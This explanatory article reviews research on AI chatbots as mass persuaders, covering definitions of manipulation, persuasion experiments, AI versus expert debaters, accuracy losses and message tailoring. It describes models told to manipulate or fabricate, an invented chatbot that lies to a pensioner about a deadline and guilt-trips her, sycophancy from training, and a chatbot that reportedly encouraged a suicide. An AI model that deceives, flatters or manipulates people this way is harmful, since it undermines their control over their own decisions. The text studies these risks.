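# Personalised mass persuasion by AI systems and its effect on existing social harms

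## What is personalised mass persuasion, and what did AI change?

Personalised mass persuasion is the deliberate attempt to change what a very large number of people believe or do by communicating with each of them separately, in words that suit the individual. Persuasion here includes both a health service trying to get people to stop smoking and a gang trying to get their savings. For most of history, nobody could afford to persuade a whole population one person at a time. Chatbots, which are programs that converse with people in text or speech, have changed that. Today's chatbots run on large language models, software that has learned from enormous amounts of text how to write more of it. One such program can hold millions of separate conversations at once and respond to what each person says.

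### Reach or attention

A television advertisement can reach millions of people, but it gives them all the same message and can't answer their objections. A canvasser on a doorstep can hear an objection and respond to it. So can a confidence trickster, who also notices which story the victim warms to and drops the rest. But both need time for each person. If a canvasser has forty proper conversations a day, a million conversations take 25,000 days of work.

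Personalisation means changing a message according to information about the individual who receives it. The practice is far older than computers, and an article in Kellogg Insight, a Northwestern University magazine, traces it back to Aristotle. Direct mail and online advertising made a rough version cheap, because a campaign could sort people into groups and send each group its own leaflet or advert.

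The best-known attempt to go further was Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that worked on American campaigns before the 2016 election, including Donald Trump's. It obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of them friends of people who had taken a personality quiz, and advertised that it could tailor political messages to a voter's personality. Newspapers exposed the data harvest in March 2018, and the company closed within two months. No good evidence emerged that its personality profiles changed votes. Its messages were also still one-way, so voters could not argue with the tailored adverts they saw.

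A language model adds the ability to reply to each person. The chatbot's operator first writes a few lines of instructions, which the user normally does not see. These set a goal, such as winning the person's support for a new bus tax. When the person sends a message, the model uses the instructions and the conversation so far to generate an answer, so a complaint about cost gets an answer about cost. Each further message gives the model more information to use. The operator can also supply the person's age, district or past conversations. Other copies of the model use the same instructions to talk to other people at the same time, and each additional conversation takes some computing time but no extra staff.

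El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, argue that this gives AI persuasion a new risk profile. The model can adjust its approach to each reply and, over a long exchange, persuade someone in steps too small to notice. They also argue that a campaign manager can listen in on a phone bank, but no human staff could review the vast number of conversations people have with chatbots.

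AI makes conversation cheap, but campaigns still have to pay to reach people. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, considers reaching people harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaign methods. That saves money, but much less than the near-elimination of canvassers' wages would suggest.

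### Rational persuasion and manipulation

Writers disagree about what "persuasion" covers. Simon limits it to changing minds with reasons that people can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as separate. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, uses it for a loose family of abilities that includes deception, building relationships and capturing attention. El-Sayed and colleagues use it to cover both rational persuasion and manipulation. This last definition suits the evidence best, because most experiments record whether a person's view changed but can't show how.

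On one definition, rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's ability to decide. Deception is a form of manipulation. Coercion, which relies on threats or irresistible incentives, is not a form of persuasion.

An invented exchange shows the difference. Ruth, a pensioner, tells a campaign's chatbot that she will vote against the bus tax because she hardly ever takes the bus. The chatbot could answer that the tax would cost her £40 a year, that the new line would stop at the clinic she mentioned earlier, and that the passenger forecasts are uncertain, with a link to the council's figures. Or it could falsely tell her that voting closes within the hour, blame people like her for patients who will miss their treatment, and keep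 asking until she gives in. Both versions have the same goal and use what Ruth has said about herself. El-Sayed and colleagues therefore see little harm in personalisation itself. Fitting an honest argument to the listener is part of arguing well, but knowing the listener also helps a manipulator find weaknesses to exploit.

It is harder to say what the false deadline, the guilt and the nagging have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) surveys several answers. One influential view holds that manipulation is hidden influence, which fits the deadline but fits nagging badly, since Ruth will almost certainly notice it. Another holds that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, that definition is too narrow, because Ruth does think the matter over, though with bad information and under pressure.

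The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed a different test in 1996. Beliefs, desires and emotions have standards. For example, a belief ought to be true, and guilt ought to fit what the person has done. Manipulating someone means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these standards. This test covers the deadline and the guilt, but not the nagging, which can work without causing a false belief or misplaced feeling. Noggle's 2025 "Mistake Account" adds a second kind of mistake, acting against one's own better judgement. If Ruth still thinks the tax is a bad idea but says yes to make the messages stop, she has made that mistake. Philosophers still dispute whether pressure always works this way, and some doubt that any single definition will cover every case.

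Real conversations also mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound medical evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session.

The distinction matters because it separates process harm, which comes from how someone is persuaded, from outcome harm, which comes from what follows. Manipulation is a process harm because it damages a person's control over their own decisions, even if the decision turns out well. The chatbot that lied to Ruth about the deadline wronged her even if the bus line succeeds and she uses it every week. If the chatbot had instead argued honestly, but the forecasts proved wrong and the town spent years paying for empty buses, Ruth would have suffered an outcome harm but no process harm.

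Not everyone accepts such a strong version of process harm. Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, denies that manipulation is even typically bad. He counts many small kindnesses as manipulation, such as soothing someone's insecurity to ease a conversation. His view is plausible when the word is used that broadly, but it does little to excuse a false deadline. Developers also have a practical reason to monitor the process, because they can check whether a model lies but can't foresee all the effects of what it says. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that outcomes depend heavily on the person. For example, advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight.

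### Who steers the conversation

In Ruth's case a campaign wrote the instruction, but a criminal could write one just as easily. Both are outsiders who use a model to persuade a target, and they still have to find people and get them talking.

A company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't have this problem, because people choose to use it. OpenAI was citing 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users by late September 2026, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*, and Meta had claimed a billion monthly Meta AI users by May 2025. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has reported that the Gemini app has also passed a billion monthly users (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*).

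The companies report these counts themselves, and the counts overlap because many people use more than one chatbot. They may also be too high. In May, the research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Gemini had 662 million monthly users when Google was announcing 900 million, though Sensor Tower's estimate for ChatGPT was about 1.1 billion. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* noted in December that OpenAI acknowledges in its own research that someone with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once. Even if the true numbers are much lower, a handful of companies can each reach hundreds of millions of people in conversation. Any of them could instruct its chatbot to favour the company's products or its owner's politics, and users would have no easy way to see the instruction.

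Advertisers can pay to reach that audience. OpenAI reported that its advertising pilot in ChatGPT passed $100 million in annualised revenue in under six weeks. A clearly labelled advert beside an answer works much like any other advert. If payment influenced the answer itself, users would mistake advertising for advice.

AI systems can influence people in ways nobody intended. After a language model has learned to write, developers train it further to shape how it behaves. In this stage, called post-training, they commonly reward the model for answers that people prefer. Because people tend to prefer agreement, the model can develop sycophancy, a habit of siding with the user whatever the facts. It can then confirm a user's fears or flatter a bad plan, though nobody instructed it to. As an example of influence that no one had designed, El-Sayed and colleagues mention a Belgian man who died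 by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot that reportedly encouraged him to end his life.

Influence that nobody steers is hard to fit into these definitions. If persuasion is a deliberate attempt, a by-product of training is not persuasion. Nor is it manipulation in Noggle's sense, which requires an agent who influences someone intentionally, according to Werner's *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (2024). Two other accounts can include such cases. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative output by its likely effect on the reader, whether or not anyone planned it. The philosopher Michael Klenk treats manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which someone influences people without caring whether the method shows them any good reason. That description could fit a company that trains its chatbot to please users and never checks how this affects them. The harm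 to the user may be the same whether or not anyone intended it, but whom to blame and what to fix differ. A hostile instruction calls for catching its author, while a sycophantic model needs different training.

### How researchers measure persuasion

Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments. Researchers recruit participants, randomly assign some to receive a message or talk to a chatbot and the rest to a control group, and then ask everyone the same questions. Suppose 500 people discuss the bus tax with a chatbot and their support afterwards averages 54 out of 100, while support averages 50 among 500 others who never discussed it. Researchers can attribute the 4-point difference to the conversation because random assignment made the groups alike in other respects.

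*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers work at Google DeepMind and tested the company's own model, Gemini 3 Pro. Participants rated a belief about public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100, and some then talked with the model for at least five exchanges. The model had a hidden goal in every conversation. In one condition the researchers also instructed it to use particular manipulative tactics, and in another they instructed it not to invent misinformation or deceive. Afterwards participants gave their view again and faced choices with real consequences, including one involving money.

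The control group in these studies read cards that already leaned towards one side, so the comparison shows what the conversation added to slanted reading matter. This is a harder test than comparing the conversation with nothing. Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative tactics as a proxy for process harm and, separately, measured changes of mind as a proxy for outcome harm. The frequency of the tactics did not consistently predict how much people changed their minds, so a model may be very persuasive with few of them or unpersuasive with many.

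Participants in a survey experiment have agreed to take part and are usually paid for their attention. A field experiment is a randomised study of people going about their ordinary activities. For example, a campaign might offer its chatbot to a random half of the addresses in a town, then use official records to compare turnout between the halves. Most households offered the chatbot would presumably ignore it, but the result would still include them.

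Researchers report their results in several units, and the bus tax can illustrate each.

| Unit | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage point (pp) | One unit on a 0 to 100 scale of agreement, or a one-in-a-hundred change in a share | Average support of 54 instead of 50 is a gain of 4 points; 43% voting yes instead of 40% is a gain of 3 |
| Standard deviation (SD) | A measure of how widely answers spread, useful for comparing different scales | If support scores have an SD of 25, a gain of 4 points is 0.16 SD |
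| Odds ratio | The odds of an event in one group divided by the odds in the other; odds are the chance that it happens over the chance that it does not | 43% gives odds of 0.75 and 40% gives 0.67, a ratio of about 1.13 |

A gain of 4 points on an agreement scale may mean that nearly everyone came to view the tax slightly more favourably and nobody switched from no to yes, so it doesn't show that four people in a hundred changed their vote. Odds ratios can also mislead, because they leave out the starting share. An odds ratio of 1.5 can mean a rise from 40% to 50%, or from 2% to only about 3%.

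## How far does one AI conversation move opinions, and why?

In survey experiments, a ten-minute chat with a persuasive chatbot typically moves people's views on a political issue by around 10 points on a 100-point scale. Views of a famous politician move less. By 2026, AI models were more persuasive than expert human persuaders in typed conversation. The best explanation so far is that the models can give a person far more information in the same time. The methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

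### The size of the shift

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran the largest of these experiments, with 42,357 people in Britain. (The article originally reported 76,977, which was later corrected.) Participants rated their agreement with a set of political statements, chatted with one of 19 language models, and then rated the statements again. The researchers instructed the model to argue for one side of an issue drawn from a list of 707. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes.

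Across versions of the experiment, people who talked to a model ended up an average of 9.4 points closer to the side it argued for than people who had no persuasive conversation. Those who initially disagreed with that side moved 15.2 points.

Some participants read a 200-word message from a model instead of talking to it. Messages from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved people by 6.1 points, and its conversations moved them by 2.9 points more. The figures for the larger GPT-4.5 were 6.9 and 3.6. Conversations were therefore about 50% more persuasive than messages. But conversations also take longer and contain more text, so the extra effect may not come from the replies themselves. In smaller experiments, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one.

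In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) took on the harder task of changing people's minds about candidates shortly before real elections. Ahead of the 2024 American presidential election, they randomly assigned 2,306 people to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversation had three rounds of messages and took about six minutes. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Smithsonian Magazine reported that the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters a little over two points towards him. People who already favoured the chatbot's candidate became only slightly more supportive.

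Lin and colleagues measured larger shifts, of about 10 points, in Canada and Poland before the 2025 national elections. They also found that a chatbot arguing for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs moved strong opponents by about 15 points. Most American voters had been hearing about Trump for years, so a chatbot probably had little new to tell them. This explanation fits earlier research on human campaigns, in which voters responded more to information about candidates they knew less about.

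Bailey and Torres put the 3.9-point shift at roughly four times the average effect of past political advertisements, but that average comes from older experiments with different participants. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested chatbots and campaign videos in the same experiment. They tested seven models on 19,145 people across two experiments.

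In the first, in August 2025, the chatbots argued that illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Conversations raised the share of people who supported this by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a video of 30 to 60 seconds. On the minimum wage, where the chatbots argued against an increase to $15 an hour, the effect was 13.6 points for conversations and 5.9 for the video. The researchers estimated the 5.9 from an earlier experiment, because a technical fault had replaced the minimum-wage video with a blank page.

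These figures count people who changed sides or stopped being neutral, so they aren't comparable with the 9.4 points of agreement in Britain. The test also favoured the chatbot, because it kept people reading and typing for seven exchanges, while the video lasted one minute. A campaign can learn from this which tool has more effect on each person who uses it, but not whether a model argues better than a human.

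### What makes one chatbot more persuasive than another

Larger models were more persuasive in the British experiments. The shift in opinion grew by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model.

Post-training mattered more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size and to differ only in OpenAI's post-training. The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. Their more successful method used a second model, which had learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3 for open-source models, which anyone can download and modify,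 but only 0.6 points to a baseline of 9.8 for commercial models. Training a model to imitate successful conversations had no measurable benefit.

Hackenburg and colleagues reported that post-training made models up to 51% more persuasive. Their method also made a small open-source model about as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. Such models can run on a laptop, so a big company's restrictions on its own chatbots won't stop someone who wants a persuasive one.

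The instructions given to the model also affected how persuasive it was. The researchers compared eight strategies, several of them from theories of persuasion. The most effective was telling the model to supply facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from a basic instruction to be as persuasive as it could. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the listener's experiences and spends much of the time listening, both did worse than the basic instruction. Giving the model information about the participant added less than one point.

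The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the best model, instruction and training could move people's opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they started out opposed.

That approach may not work for every model. Chen and colleagues compared the same information instruction with a plain request to persuade. In their second experiment, in November 2025, the information instruction made two models slightly more persuasive but nearly halved the persuasive effect of a third.

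| Model | Gain with plain instruction (pp) | Gain with information instruction (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The gains are increases in the share of participants who took the chatbot's side. Most differences between the columns are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, but an older OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, had also become less persuasive with the information instruction in August. Averaged over both instructions, Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive in both experiments and xAI's Grok was the least. Finding out how persuasive a new model is therefore requires testing it with more than one instruction.

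### AI against human persuaders

The studies available by early 2025 suggested that language models persuade about as well as people do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies, with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

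This result conflicts with the newer ones less than it seems to. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, models that were already old by then. Seven of the 12 compared single written messages. If a person and a model each write one short message, the model's ability to write quickly and at length gives it no advantage.

Hölbling and colleagues estimated that conversation favours AI by about half a standard deviation compared with single messages, after controlling for the model and the topic.

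That figure deserves little weight, because the analysis fitted five factors to only 12 data points and ranked GPT-3 above GPT-4. An earlier experiment in the same series as the one by Chen and colleagues provides better evidence that newer models matter. It found no significant difference between a chatbot and campaign advertisements, whereas the 2026 experiments found a clear difference in a very similar setting.

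One of the seven studies had already pointed to an AI advantage. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), persuaders tried to steer people towards particular answers in an online quiz. Quiz takers followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's suggestions more often than those of human persuaders who had a financial incentive to succeed. But those humans were online crowd workers with no special skill.

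In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against more skilled human persuaders. Their website paired each participant at random with a human or an AI persuader, without saying which, for a typed conversation about one of ten British policy proposals. The AI persuaders were versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, all given the information instruction. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.

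| Persuader | Number | Preparation | Average shift against control (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Eight hours of paid research and about five practice conversations | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About eight more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
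| AI | Six models | The information instruction | About 12.9 |

The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who had competed over three weeks to persuade strangers on the same website. The debaters, who also chose the ten proposals, had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and earned £140 an hour for taking part. The best performers in each of these expert groups could win up to £1,000.

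AI was more persuasive than every human group. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the human groups. The researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect separately, and the highest of these 318 estimates was 9.9 points, for a coached debater.

The second study tested whether coaching could help debaters learn from the AI that had outperformed them. For this, 43 debaters returned for two four-hour sessions. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's opinion. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in those conversations. Afterwards, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims per conversation. But the average opinion shift they produced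 rose by only about one point, too little to distinguish from chance, and the AI in that study still shifted opinions by 4.1 points more than they did.

The result covers typed conversation between strangers, which is how text-message campaigns and online scams often work, but not how debaters or canvassers usually work. The website blocked pasting, so nobody could use prepared answers. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that people might do better face to face or with listeners who already know and trust them, and that experienced salespeople or politicians might be tougher opponents.

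### Why speed and length matter

In the second study, the AI without limits wrote 294 words per reply and began in under a second, while elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held one group of AI persuaders to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

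This is the most informative test in the series because the same models, with the same knowledge, lost their lead when they could no longer write faster and at greater length than people. If the AI's advantage had come from choosing better words or reading the listener more shrewdly, some of it should have survived in short messages. Keeping people talking doesn't explain the advantage either, since conversations with the limited and unlimited AI had the same number of turns.

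Suppose Ruth, the pensioner in the bus-tax example, says she hardly ever takes the bus. In a minute and a half, a debater might type one good point about the clinic. In that time, a chatbot would have given her the route, the cost per household, the results from a similar town and an answer to her next objection. Over six replies of average length, she would read about 1,760 words from the chatbot and 320 from the debater.

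The researchers think the persuasion comes from the extra claims. Limiting the AI cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants' ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by almost 12 points, and their ratings of how well it understood them fell by about 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and AIs.

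The 2025 experiments had shown a similar pattern, in which each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. It isn't clear why more claims would be more persuasive. Each one might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular listener cares about. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case, without weighing the individual claims.

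But the limited AI was slower as well as briefer, so the number of claims was not all that changed, and a 90-second wait gives people time to think of objections. The test therefore shows that speed and length together produce the advantage. The evidence that the claims themselves persuade people is mostly correlational.

Lin and colleagues came closer to testing the claims directly. When they barred their chatbots from using facts and evidence, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban may make a model worse at conversation generally, so some of the drop may be unrelated to the loss of facts.

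The researchers' own analysis fits the information theory badly. They used a language model to rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies and found no relationship between citing sources and numbers and how far people's opinions moved. Urging people to act, for instance by signing a petition, had the strongest positive relationship. The cause may run the other way, because a chatbot is more likely to suggest a petition to someone it is already persuading. The rating for sources and numbers also doesn't measure how many factual claims a chatbot makes, since it can make thirty without naming a source for any of them.

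Still, the conflict remains, and the information instruction did make GPT-5 less persuasive. The evidence that speed and length give AI an advantage is stronger than the evidence for any particular account of what content makes a chatbot persuasive. Confident language is one explanation that has held up poorly. In the quiz experiment, emphatic words such as "absolutely" seemed to explain part of the AI's lead, but in the 2026 experiments AI used fewer of them than people did.

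### Are people better informed afterwards?

If chatbots persuade with facts, their success might be welcome. Stafford takes this view in *Language models are persuasive*, arguing that language models change minds as anyone else does, by citing evidence and making arguments, rather than by finding magic words. A referee of the article by Lin and colleagues made a related point in the journal's published *Peer Review File*, suggesting that polite and fairly accurate chatbots might be mildly reassuring compared with cable news and social media.

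In the 2025 British experiments, an AI fact-checker that the researchers had validated against professionals rated 81% of the AI models' claims as accurate. But accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. With the information instruction, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy also fell with that instruction, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The training method that made open-source models more persuasive also made them slightly less accurate.

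False claims do not seem to be more persuasive than true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, and it became less accurate without becoming more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both this study and the one by Lin and colleagues, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." More likely, a model that has to produce many facts starts to run out of accurate ones.

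The average chatbot in the 2025 experiments made 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16% were inaccurate, or about five true claims and one false one. The most persuasive combination made 22.5 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, or about 16 true and seven false. Someone who talked to it would have heard more true claims than average, but also about seven times as many false ones.

People can't reliably tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. In the 2026 experiments, participants' suspicion that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with a feeling of having learned a lot, so that feeling is poor evidence of learning.

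The quiz experiment offers a more direct test, since its questions had right answers. Claude was better than people at steering quiz takers towards both correct and incorrect answers. Whether the quiz takers ended up knowing more depended on which way the researchers had told Claude to steer them.

Even a perfectly accurate chatbot would leave out the other side's best evidence if its operator wanted it to. Argyle points out in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that persuasion serves democracy only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. To find out whether a conversation helped people do that, researchers would have to test them before and after it on facts that favour each side.

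The errors may also favour one side. Lin and colleagues checked 8,134 statements and found that chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, in all three countries and with all 12 models they tested. The typical statement still scored 90 out of 100 for accuracy, and less accurate chatbots were no more persuasive. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, suspect that an imbalance in the information in the models explains the difference, but the experiment could not establish the cause.

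### What a paid participant's answer can show

These experiments show that a conversation changed people's answers, and they are also a good way to compare methods. Effects in paid online samples tend to correlate with those in nationally representative surveys, so an instruction that works better in one will probably work better in the other, even if the size of the effect differs.

People asked right after the conversation might answer out of politeness or guess what the researchers want to hear. Lin and colleagues' participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The best check is to ask again much later, when participants have less reason to please anyone. About a third of the shift among Americans remained after some 41 days. In the 2025 British experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

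In the longest follow-up, most of AI's effect on opinions had faded. Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of their participants for their views again in September 2026, in most cases about ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. AI's lead over people had therefore shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. Some of the change in opinion was evidently real, since participants would hardly still be answering out of politeness ten months later.

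One referee for Lin and colleagues noted that a committed supporter who moves from 100 to 98 has barely changed their view, and asked how many people had crossed the midpoint. Another warned against drawing conclusions about election results from a shift of two or three points, and added that people who agree to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to it.

Nobody argued for the other side during the conversation, but Vargiu and Nai point out that voters in an election hear many competing messages and can ignore any of them.

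## Does tailoring the message to the person add anything?

Tailoring the message usually adds very little. In the largest experiment, giving a chatbot information about the person it was talking to raised its persuasive effect by less than half a point on a 100-point scale, and several smaller experiments showed no clear gain. Messages matched to a reader's personality have done somewhat better. The results are hard to compare because researchers use the word "personalised" for four different practices.

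### Four kinds of personalisation

Ruth, the pensioner who opposes the bus tax, can illustrate all four.

| Kind | What the model receives | What Ruth might read |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic data | Her age, sex, education, party and so on | An argument about cheaper travel for pensioners |
| Psychological profile | Scores for her personality or moral values | An appeal to loyalty to the town, if she scores high on loyalty |
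| Her own objections | Whatever she types | An answer to her point that she hardly ever takes the bus |
| Memory | Notes on her earlier conversations | A reminder that she worried last week about getting to the clinic |

In each case, the operator usually adds text to the model's instructions or conversation, and the model uses it when writing. Demographic data takes a few lines. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, told the model that it was an expert in microtargeting, which means writing different messages for narrow groups or single people. They listed a person's attributes and asked for an argument of about 200 words to persuade that person. They also told the model not to mention the attributes, so readers wouldn't notice the tailoring.

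A psychological profile takes more work, because the operator first has to find out what the person is like. Researchers can do this with a questionnaire, or software can estimate personality from the text a person reads. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) examined the second approach in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*.

An AI system can answer a person's objections without preparation, because the person raises them in the conversation. Some researchers also ask people to explain their view beforehand and put the explanation into the system's instructions.

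In *Tailored to you*, an experiment by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), a model summarised each participant's conversations at the end of the day, and the researchers added the summary to the chatbot's instructions for the next day. These summaries were the chatbot's only information about earlier days.

### Demographic data

Hackenburg and Margetts found that messages tailored to demographic attributes were no more persuasive than untailored ones. The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz warned against reading too much into this result, arguing that tailoring to a trait should work only if the person cares about that trait. A retired woman may not think of herself as a pensioner, for example, so an argument written for pensioners would be no more persuasive to her than a general one. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that their result was not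 conclusive. They had tested one model and one way of instructing it, and they expected later experiments to find some advantage from tailoring.

The best-known evidence for tailoring comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. In their experiment, 900 people each debated online for ten minutes on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent saw the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The odds that people came to agree more with their opponent were 81.2% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with this data than when it was a human without it.

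The 81% figure can be understood by comparing pairs of people, in which one person debated GPT-4 when it had the data and the other debated a human who didn't. Excluding pairs in which both opponents were equally persuasive, GPT-4 was the more persuasive one in 64.4% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if neither kind of opponent had an advantage. The figure doesn't mean that GPT-4 persuaded 81% of people, or 81% more people.

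The same conversion gives about 55% for GPT-4 without the data and about 46% for humans with the data, each compared with humans without the data. Neither figure differs reliably from 50%.

GPT-4 was more persuasive with the data than without it in about 60% of unequal pairs, but the margin of error runs from 49% to 69%. Salvi and colleagues originally called this difference statistically significant, but they had made a calculation error, which they fixed in an *Author Correction* in September 2026. They now say that the comparison can't establish any advantage from personalisation.

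*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), which appeared a month after the correction, still credits personalisation with the 81.2% and describes its decisive role as a matter of consensus. But the 81.2% comes from comparing AI that tailored its messages with humans who did not, so it combines the effect of tailoring with the effect of using AI.

Argyle and colleagues made a cleaner comparison. In two experiments with nearly 3,700 Americans, GPT-4 argued against each participant's view on immigration or on what teachers may say in class. It used one of four approaches:

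- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to what the participant had said about themselves
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued its case
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a technique from therapy in which questions lead people to find their own reasons to change

The researchers expected the effects to grow in that order. Instead, all four approaches moved people by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, except for the motivational interview on immigration, which had no clear effect. Neither tailoring nor conversation clearly beat the generic message. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of 2 points or more, but could have missed a smaller advantage.

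The 2025 British experiments did detect a smaller effect from tailoring. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods. The simplest was to add the participant's initial rating and a written explanation of it to the chatbot's instructions. They also trained models on earlier conversations paired with this information and nine demographic and political facts about each participant. Finally, they gave the same information to a second model, which chose among the chatbot's draft replies.

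Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points, with a margin of error from 0.22 to 0.64, and no single method added more than one point. The instruction to supply facts and evidence added roughly five times as much. A gain of 0.43 points is far smaller than Argyle and colleagues could have detected, so the two results agree better than they first seem to.

Tailoring can also backfire if the data are wrong. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) sorted Americans into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Each participant read six short social media posts for cancer charities, some written by GPT-4.5 and some by people, and could give away a ten-cent bonus. Some posts addressed the reader's own group and others a very different one, so an older religious conservative might see a post aimed at young secular liberals.

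In the first study, tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones, and mismatched posts raised less. In the second, tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus and generic ones 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both studies, so better tailoring by the model can't explain why tailoring did better in the second. In both studies, readers rated GPT-4.5's mismatched posts as less persuasive than its generic ones. A campaign that relied on outdated or wrong voter data might therefore do better without tailoring.

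### Personality and moral values

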